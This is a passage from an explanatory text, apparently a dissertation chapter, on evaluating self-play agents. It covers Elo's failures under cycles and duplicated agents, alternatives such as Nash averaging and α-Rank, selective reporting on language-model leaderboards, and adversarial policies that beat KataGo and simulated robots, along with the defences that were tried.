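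Suppose each snapshot beats the previous one in 64% of games, and no other pairs play. The ratings rise by 100 points per snapshot, so the tenth is rated 900 points above the first and is predicted to beat it in 99.4% of games. But those two have never played each other, and the ratings would be the same even if the tenth would lose every game to the first.

The true result is known for the disc game with a window of ten. Each new agent lies 16.4 degrees ahead of its predecessor. If its score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, it beats that predecessor in 64% of games.

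| Snapshot | Points above the first snapshot | Predicted win rate against the first | True win rate against the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 100 | 64% | 64% |
| 10th | 900 | 99.4% | 77% |
| 12th | 1,100 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 17th | 1,600 | 99.99% | 0.5% |
| 23rd | 2,200 | More than 99.99% | 50% |

The 23rd snapshot is the same agent as the first. Unity's method would give different numbers, but its Elo curve would also keep rising, because an agent circling this way beats all ten snapshots in its window.

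The Elo rating can also fall while the agent gets better. In the Unity forum post *Is Entropy considered when calculating ELO?*, amos657 (2023) reported a falling rating for an agent that was winning 90% of its fights against the model it had started from. One possible cause is that Unity's program determines the winner from the sign of the last reward, so it records a draw that ends with a small penalty as a loss.

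Freezing the snapshots and testing them all against the same opponents gives a more informative curve. *ShuttleArena* (2026) does this for simulated badminton. It tabulates each snapshot's win rate against each opponent, then fits a Bradley–Terry curve to summarise the table. The curve levelled off after about 3 million steps when training used only the most recent opponents, and after 5 to 6 million when it drew opponents more broadly. Results varied between runs, and the paper warns against reading much into small differences between neighbouring snapshots.

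A developer's own Elo estimate can be far off even when it is based on games against outside opponents. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined 34 chess programs written by AI coding agents. Fifteen came with their own scripts for estimating Elo, and 11 of these scripts overestimated the program's rating by 200 to 1,100 points. The other four came within 150 points of an outside assessment. Two of those four used at least 100 games at each of several opponent strengths.

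### A cycle and a copy

Three agents can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of games. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, which is half overall. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for every match. Every prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and playing more games doesn't reduce the error.

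If we add an exact copy of C, it ties with the original on average. A then has two opponents that usually beat it, and B has two that it usually beats.

| Agent | Total before the copy | Total after the copy | Rating after the copy, relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.3 | −35 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.7 | +35 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Copy of C | – | 1.5 | 0 |

B is now rated 70 points above A, so Elo gives A a 40% chance of beating B, but the true figure is still 70% because neither agent has changed. Adding more copies makes the error larger.

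| Copies of C in the field, including the original | B's lead over A | Predicted win rate of A against B | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70 | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 218 | 22% | 70% |
| Very many | Almost 294 | 16% | 70% |

An Elo rating describes a player relative to a particular field of opponents. This is a problem for self-play because a training run produces hundreds of near-copies of the same agent, and a researcher may well include many of them in a tournament. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the problem can also affect training when ratings decide which agents survive, as in population-based training. An agent can then spread because the population happens to contain many opponents it beats.

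An agent's Elo rating can depend on which other agents are in the tournament, even when one player's rating is fixed. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes a baseline agent at 1000, but in preliminary experiments the ratings of unchanged agents still varied significantly when the set of agents changed. The paper therefore uses win rates as its main measure and reports Elo only as a supplement.

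### Transitive games that Elo gets wrong

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. The paper uses the ordinary definition of a transitive game, in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, but the margins need not add up.

In a simple version of their example, player 1 beats each of the other two players in 60% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. Player 1 is the best player, but its win probabilities add up to only 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while player 2's add up to 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore rates player 2 about 39 points higher and gives player 1 only a 44% chance of beating player 2. In general, if player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, the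 fit wrongly rates player 2 above player 1 whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1.

This happens because Elo requires the odds to multiply. If player 1 has odds of 1.5 to 1 against player 2, and player 2 has odds of 19 to 1 against player 3, then player 1 should have odds of 28.5 to 1 against player 3, but its actual odds are 1.5 to 1. A cautious player, for example, might have only a small advantage over every opponent.

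Bertrand and colleagues therefore use two numbers for each player, a strength u and a consistency v:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big)$$

When all the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite. A player with high consistency beats weaker opponents more reliably and also loses more reliably to stronger ones. Player 1 in the example would have high strength but low consistency.

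To test this, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the match-ups in a table of results and tried to predict them from the rest. Elo's predictions were almost perfect in an artificial game that followed its assumptions. In a purely cyclic disc game, they were typically off by about 28 percentage points, while the two-number method remained almost exact. The two-number method also predicted better than Elo on average across the games Czarnecki and colleagues collected for their spinning-top study, especially in cyclic ones such as Blotto. It can represent cycles because it is a form of the disc game, but when the players form a cycle, their strengths no longer rank them.

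Vadori and Savani (2024) replied in *Ordinal Potential-Based Player Rating* that Elo does preserve the order in a transitive game if the results first go through a suitable mathematical transformation. In the extreme case where each match-up counts only as won or lost, player 1 has two wins, player 2 one and player 3 none, which gives the correct order. Even after the transformation, a single number per player can't represent a cycle, so Vadori and Savani train a neural network to split a game into a transitive and a cyclic part, giving priority to getting the winner of each match-up right.

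### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues had already proposed multidimensional Elo, or mElo, to deal with cycles. It keeps the ordinary rating r but adds at least two more numbers per player. In the simplest version these are a and b, and the predicted probability is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

The last two terms are the score in the disc game. Ratings account for overall strength, and each player's position on a disc accounts for which styles beat which.

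"Re-evaluating Evaluation" tests multidimensional Elo, an extension of Elo that can represent cycles (A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). It uses published results from eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle: Zen, an AlphaGo version that used a value network (which estimates who is winning), and another that used a policy network (which suggests moves).

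| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while mElo predicted the right one in all three. But eight programs have only 28 pairings, and mElo was fitted to them with up to 24 parameters, so some of the improvement is unsurprising. mElo's ratings can also still be manipulated by adding copies of agents, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes.

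### Nash averaging

For the problem of copies, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging. It uses the same idea as policy-space response oracles, treating each agent as a single move in a larger game. Two imaginary players each choose an agent, or a random mixture of agents, and the score is the log-odds that one choice beats the other. The method then works in two steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
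2. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a third of the weight, and all three have a rating of zero. If a copy of C is added, A and B keep a third each, C and its copy get a sixth each, and all the ratings are still zero. A researcher can therefore include as many agents as possible without worrying about duplicates. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, used the method to choose its test teams from ten that had trained in different ways.

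The main drawback is that a tiny change in one win rate can shift the ratings a lot. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle. The equilibrium then puts nearly all its weight on A and C, and all three agents get a rating of zero. If A wins 50.1% instead, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight. B's rating then depends only on its games against A and falls by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points, even though B's own results haven't changed.

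An agent outside the equilibrium also has no influence on the ratings, however different its style. When the method chooses tasks as well as agents, the same is true of tasks outside the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied with the best programs, which suggested that the usual average overstated the programs' lead. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that such a rating may rest on a few tasks despite a wealth of data. Balduzzi and colleagues also write that the method is only as good as its data and works best with a diverse set of agents.

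### Match records, α-Rank and votes

The simplest alternative is to publish a table of every agent's win rate against every other. The table shows cycles directly, and the lowest entry in an agent's row is its worst result. However, the table gives no overall ranking, and its size grows with the square of the number of agents. The lowest entry can also be misleading. If an agent is exactly as good as each of 100 opponents and plays 100 games against each, its worst observed win rate will be about 37% by chance. A researcher should replay a suspicious match-up before calling it a weakness.

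α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks agents by simulating evolution. It imagines a population whose members all use the same policy. Now and then one member tries another policy, which is more likely to take over if it beats the current one. The share of time that the population spends on each policy in the long run determines its rank. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the motivation was that Nash equilibria become intractable to compute with more than two players or in games that are not zero-sum. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses α-Rank alongside Elo because Elo cannot represent cycles.

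Copies distort α-Rank too. In the cycle of A, B and C, the population spends a third of its time on each. After C is copied, two policies can replace A, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. If a policy that beats the current one can always replace it and one that loses to it never can, A's share of the time drops to 20% and B's rises to 40%, while C and its copy get 20% each. α-Rank then puts B above A, as Elo does.

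Voting methods treat each task as a voter. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the example of 57 Atari games, with the agents ranked in each game by their average scores. An election rule then combines the 57 rankings into one. This avoids comparing points in one game with points in another, but it ignores how far apart the agents' scores are. When agents play each other, each opponent can be treated as a voter, with the agents ranked by how well they do against it.

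Some voting rules protect against duplicate candidates, but none of them is meant to ignore duplicate voters, since two people with the same opinion should get two votes. So a copy of C adds a second vote that ranks B first. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) consider protection against duplicate candidates alone insufficient for leaderboards where anyone can submit questions.

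### Language-model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The site launched in 2023 with Elo ratings and later switched to a Bradley–Terry fit. Developers choose which versions to release partly by their ratings, so a leaderboard can shape models somewhat as an opponent pool shapes an agent, even though the models don't play against each other in training.

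Liu and colleagues simulated this. Each model had different levels of ability in several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. In every round, a developer added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models specialised in the skills that happened to be most common in the prompts. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to build a test, made the specialisation stronger.

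They then tested duplicates on 17 real models and 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. With 250 copies, that model fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under a rating based on game theory, even with 500 copies. This rating extends Nash averaging to three players. One picks a prompt that separates the models, and the other two each pick a model to answer it. Without the duplicates, the two rankings mostly agreed, with a few models moving by one or two places.

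Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model, so the original order may reflect a bias toward its own answers. That bias would not explain why duplicates changed one ranking and not the other. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed another rating that duplicates cannot distort. They describe it as the first such rating for games that can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum.

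A leaderboard can also mislead because developers choose which results become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million Arena votes from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

Publishing only the best of several scores raises a model's rating even if the versions are identical. The researchers showed this by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If someone entered 27 identical copies with the same margin, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between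 them.

When a company picks the highest-rated of several different versions, the winner may really be the one that voters prefer, but its rating is still biased upwards compared with that of a model from a company that enters only one. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to estimate the gain, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 versions in its summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the text. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

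Singh and colleagues found two other problems that resemble those of an opponent pool. First, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with 3.3% for those from Reka, a smaller company, so the larger companies got far more examples of what users ask. In one experiment, raising the share of such examples in the training data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Second, the website had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. Bradley–Terry can compare models that were never paired, but only through chains of shared opponents, and removing models weakens those chains.

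Even honest votes may not fit a single scale. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry can hold exactly within each category of prompt and still fail for the overall win rate. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where model A beats B in 90% of cases and B beats C in 90%. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats C in 98.8%. The other half are about writing, where all three models are equal. Overall, A beats B in 70% of cases and B beats C in 70%. A single rating would predict from these results that A beats C in 84% of cases, but the actual figure is 74%.

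*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) adds that some pairs of models meet far more often than others. If models A and C met mostly on coding prompts, their overall rating gap would exaggerate A's advantage in writing.

### Where Elo works well

Elo's main advantage is that it needs little data. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) rated 167 players, which could form 13,861 pairs. Each player had at least 400 matches against random opponents, so most didn't need a long series against each of the others. Ratings fitted separately on two halves of the prompts gave nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.989). Both halves used the same players and judge, so this tests the ratings' stability but not whether they would hold in another field.

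Reducing results to wins and losses may also lose very little information. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance, Bradley–Terry ratings of 29 language models correlated at 0.993 with their accuracy. Both measures came from the same answers, so they were likely to agree.

Elo was designed for chess and seems to suit it fairly well. Bertrand and colleagues analysed more than 4.7 million online games between strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their method found a fully transitive pattern. In StarCraft II, the pattern it found was less clearly transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. A transitive pattern doesn't guarantee that the odds multiply as Elo requires, but it rules out the worst errors. If the field is also varied and contains few near-copies, a large rating gap is good evidence that the higher-rated player is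 better against opponents like those in the field.

A high Elo rating is weak evidence that a player has no serious weakness. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 100 equally rated opponents, and one of them then finds a plan that beats it every time. The agent's average falls only to 89.1%, and its rating drops by about 17 points. If none of the opponents knows the plan, the rating doesn't change, which is how Go programs with very high ratings could still lose to opponents trained to beat them.

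## Testing a trained agent by training an opponent to beat it

To look for weaknesses that a rating doesn't reveal, researchers can freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent to beat it, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The opponent's score in a fresh set of games gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Exploiters in a league also search for weaknesses, but they do so during training, while the agent can still learn from its losses.

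The opponent may get a high score because it is the better player, as Rerun probably did against OpenAI Five. An opponent that has found a specific weakness usually loses to players that the agent beats easily.

A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore suggest in *Approximate Exploitability* also looking at how much training the opponent needs before it starts to win.

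### Exact and learned best responses

An exact best response requires going through the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for the limit version of two-player Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and hopeless for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Timbers and colleagues developed a substitute called approximate best response, which combines learning with search. Before each move, the new opponent does the following:

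1. It guesses the frozen agent's hidden cards, giving more weight to hands with which the agent would have been likely to play as it did.
2. It simulates ways the game could continue, using the agent's own policy to predict the agent's moves.
3. Where a simulation stops before the end of the game, it estimates the result with a neural network trained on its earlier games.
4. It repeats this many times and picks a move that the simulations favoured.

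To see how much this method misses, Timbers and colleagues tried it on two games small enough for an exact calculation. They trained opponents to beat a player that moves at random and a network trained by a standard gradient method. The table shows the sum of the opponent's average winnings from each seat.

| Game | Frozen player | Exact best response | Learned opponent | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
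| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained network | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc hold'em | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc hold'em | Trained network | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

The learned opponent came close but always fell short. The trained networks were also slightly more exploitable than the random player, which an ordinary match would not have revealed. In Leduc hold'em, a program very close to equilibrium won 0.72 per game from the trained network, while a best response would have won about 2.39. The near-equilibrium program exposed only 30% of the weakness because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

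A learned opponent can miss weaknesses that another method finds, and the reverse is also true. Local best response, an older method for poker, looks a short way ahead and assumes that the agent will call every bet after that. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, it won 99% of the maximum possible from a player that always calls, while the learned opponent won only 69%. Against a random player, local best response won 65% and the learned opponent won 99%. Researchers can run both methods and keep the higher figure, since each gives a valid lower bound on how much an opponent could win from the agent.

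Training an opponent is a poor choice when an exact calculation is possible. For a simple Leduc policy, the exact calculation took about 30 microseconds, while the learned attack took 150 seconds.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A new opponent that loses may simply have learned badly, like the weak exploiters in some leagues. Timbers and colleagues had this problem in chess when they trained their own version of AlphaZero and attacked snapshots from different stages of its training. The attack beat the snapshot saved after 50,000 updates but failed against those saved after 100,000 or more.

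The later snapshots were still far from unbeatable, even though the attacker failed to beat them. Even with search, the program could not beat Stockfish above level 5, a modest setting of that chess program. The researchers think the attacker failed because it started from random play and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from.

Their attack on a Go version of AlphaZero succeeded at every level of search they tried, although the weakness took longer to find with more search. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed because it evaluated its position as winning, and it lost under computer scoring rules. Human players would have removed the attacker's hopeless stones before counting and given AlphaZero the win. The attack therefore found a real mistake under the rules AlphaZero was playing by, but it is weak evidence of how well AlphaZero would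 do against a person.

### Robots that win by falling over

The attack can also work without any search. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated wrestlers and footballers that Bansal and colleagues had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, and could see their victim's actions but not its network. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

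In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner. A blocker trained specifically to beat that runner won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, then had the runner play the same two blockers again.

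| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see an ordinary blocker, as expected, but it was almost unbeatable when it could not see the attacker. The runner was therefore able to cross the line, and it fell because it saw the attacker's body.

The attacker won by finding particular positions that the runner's network handled badly, not just by being unlike anything from training. An opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp were also unlike anything from training, but they won less than 1% of games against the same runner. When the researchers recorded activity inside the victims' networks, the attackers produced the most unusual patterns, slightly more unusual than those from random opponents.

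Results in sumo were weaker. A sumo attacker loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One humanoid victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but attackers trained against two others won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a player that fell before any contact lost, instead of getting a draw as in the original game. Attacks on four-legged sumo players did much worse, perhaps because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers that its victim observes (15 instead of 24).

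The obvious repair is to train the runner against its attacker. Training it only against the attacker cut the attacker's wins from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents gave similar protection and preserved more of that ability, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they did so by lying in the runner's way and tripping it. Tripping is a more ordinary way to win, so the repair had perhaps removed the strangest part of the weakness.

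### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at what they did, and a much stronger agent might not have the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. KataGo plays about as well as a weak professional without search, and far better than any human with it. The amount of search is counted in visits, each of which extends one of the lines of play KataGo is considering. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

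The attacker could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights. During games it could only place stones or pass. Its training resembled KataGo's own, with three main changes. First, it played frozen copies of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Third, it began against early, weak snapshots of KataGo and moved to a stronger one once it won more than half its games. When it reached the latest network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search. This progression gave the attacker wins to learn from at every stage, which the chess attack had lacked.

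The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, much like the scoring trick against AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

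The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly closes in. KataGo could easily save the ring for much of this time, but fails to detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

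| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Original | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 36 of 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits it would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a move that lost a winning game at 1,600 visits, and searched them again with more visits. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a correct move in eight of them. The attacker partly makes up for this by choosing traps that take more moves to close, so the loss comes too many moves ahead for the search to find.

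The attack used less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training but about 14% as much computing, mostly because KataGo's searches require so much of it. An earlier version of the attacker needed only half as much computing to win 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Weak players, human experts and other programs

The attacker loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the attacker. This cycle rules out the explanation that probably applies to Rerun, that the new opponent is better overall. It also fits poorly with the spinning-top picture, in which cycles should become rarer as players get stronger, because this cycle spans nearly the whole range of human skill, from an attacker below amateur level to KataGo, which is far beyond human ability.

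Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out its plan without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the online Go server KGS, and won again after giving that program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

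Other people have since used the same plan against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker was less successful against programs other than KataGo, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It had never played either program before, and its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. People presumably did better because they understood the idea and could adapt it.

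KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. This should lower confidence in any agent whose main evidence of robustness is a long record of public games. Players may have no reason to build a ring that looks pointless, and they learn little about the program's weaknesses when they lose quickly.

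### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The same kind of change taught AlphaZero to solve the Penrose chess puzzles. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

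Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each by training new attackers against the defended program.

| Defence | Best new attack at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The first defence continued KataGo's own repair. Its developers had added more positions as people found new versions of the trick, until a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from such a position. The attacker that won 56% of games used a larger, longer ring than before. A separate attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, in a spot where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This attacker won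 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but won fewer when KataGo searched more.

The second defence repeated two training steps for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. By the end, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker, which trained after the defender had finished, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, and its training used 26% as much computing as the defender's. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them in ways that hardly matter to a human defender.

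This experiment also produced a second misleading failure. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the same final defender, starting from an early version of the original attack. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. Anyone who had tried only this attack would have concluded that a moderate amount of search made the defender safe.

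The third defence replaced the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

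None of the defences stopped new attacks, but they may have made slow progress. Attacks on the repaired programs generally needed more computing for each percentage point of wins, and some stopped working when the defender searched more. Defending against a fixed attack takes fairly little computing. In the arms race, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defender, so a faster way of finding attacks would allow many more rounds. It is an open question whether enough rounds would eventually cover every kind of ring, and the results so far don't suggest that the defender was close to doing so.

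### Exploiters in Street Fighter

The Go programs learned by self-play, without exploiters. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested more elaborate opponent pools. They trained agents for Street Fighter II by five methods, with both players using the same character, and picked the highest-rated agent from each method. They then froze these agents and trained a new opponent against each one until the opponent stopped improving, using the same algorithm and settings for each. *Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 dissertation mentioned at the start, reprints their measurements.

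An unexploitable agent would hold its opponent to about 50%. Each cell gives the result for the agent playing on the left, then for the one playing on the right.

| Training method | Elo rating | Win rate of the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in computer player only | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
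| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced the highest-rated agent in the table, but that agent was still almost completely exploitable. The right-hand column barely follows the ratings. Among agents playing on the right, the league's is rated 584 points above the one from the slower-learning pair, so it should win about 97% of games between them. Yet new opponents beat the league's agent four percentage points more often than the other agent. That gap is within the spread between repeated runs, so the safest reading is that the higher rating brought no measurable gain in robustness.

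However, these agents were not strong, and most had lower ratings than the game's built-in computer player, which was rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right. Some of the new opponents may therefore have won by playing better in general, as Rerun probably did. Li and colleagues did not check whether their exploiters lost to weaker players. But people beat these agents with the low kicks described at the start, which does point to a specific weakness.

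Unlike AlphaStar's league, this one also had no human games from which the exploiters could learn a variety of good strategies. Its agents all began from a policy trained against the toughest built-in player. The large StarCraft leagues used far more computing too. So the result shows that exploiters don't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't establish how exploitable AlphaStar was, which nobody measured in this way.

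### Is self-play to blame?

There are three candidate causes for these failures, and they predict different things.

| Suspected cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Agents trained against other kinds of opponent should be much harder to exploit |
| The network | A different design should remove the weakness, and extra examples should help little |
| Too little coverage | Examples of the attack should stop it, while variants missing from the examples should still work |

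Tseng and colleagues lean towards self-play as the explanation. The ring attack works on many Go programs, and changing the network didn't stop it, but the programs all still learned by playing opponents with the same strength and habits as themselves. If both copies misjudge rings, neither has a reason to build or attack one. This is an argument by elimination, though, and they acknowledge that deep learning in general could also be the cause.

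The Street Fighter results suggest that self-play is not the only cause of exploitable strategies. The agent that trained only against the built-in player had never played a copy of itself, yet new opponents beat it 99% of the time. Agents trained with larger pools did only slightly better. The 99% result still fits the coverage explanation well, because a fixed computer player is an even narrower training partner than a copy of the agent. It also leaves the question open for Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest using policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method to discover ring attacks during training, but they did not test either.

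The network explanation looks wrong in its simplest form, which is that these networks cannot represent the right answer. In 250 games against the first attacker, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The attacker's much smaller network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, and it won 98.8%. Both networks had the same kind of design, and the attacker's, which had seen such positions, judged them correctly. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds that attacks work when the victim sees the full state of a simple environment, so the problem isn't limited to networks that must interpret a complicated scene.

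Gaps in the positions seen during training explain the most. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original attacker, as it should if KataGo had simply seen too few of them, but new versions of the ring then beat it. Different snapshots of KataGo have different gaps, which also explains why each attack works best on the target it was trained against. As the first Go attacker specialised in the latest KataGo, its win rate against an older, weaker snapshot fell to about 22%.

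Coverage alone doesn't fully explain the failure. A human amateur who has seen the trick once or twice can defend against a larger ring or one with different stones inside, but the defended program still could not after nine rounds of training. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one of which contained a ring. The difference was concentrated in a few parts of one layer, and the defensive training had changed the network in the same places. Training therefore seems to change the part of the network that deals with rings, but each example corrects the program's play only in similar positions.

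The most plausible explanation is that an agent's weaknesses come both from its training opponents, which determine the situations it meets, and from how its network generalises from those situations to new ones. A better opponent pool would improve the range of situations but might do little for generalisation. Measuring how much it helps requires training the same network with the same amount of computing against different opponents, then attacking every version equally hard.

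## What changes when only the opponents change

The Street Fighter experiments attacked every agent equally hard, but the agents had been trained with quite different methods. Other studies keep the learner nearly the same and change mainly its opponents. They test the agents against players from outside the training pool, usually without training a new opponent to attack them. Their results seem to conflict. In one card game, agents did better against unfamiliar players after training against more outside opponents, while in another the best training opponent was the agent's current self.

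### A card game with more outsiders

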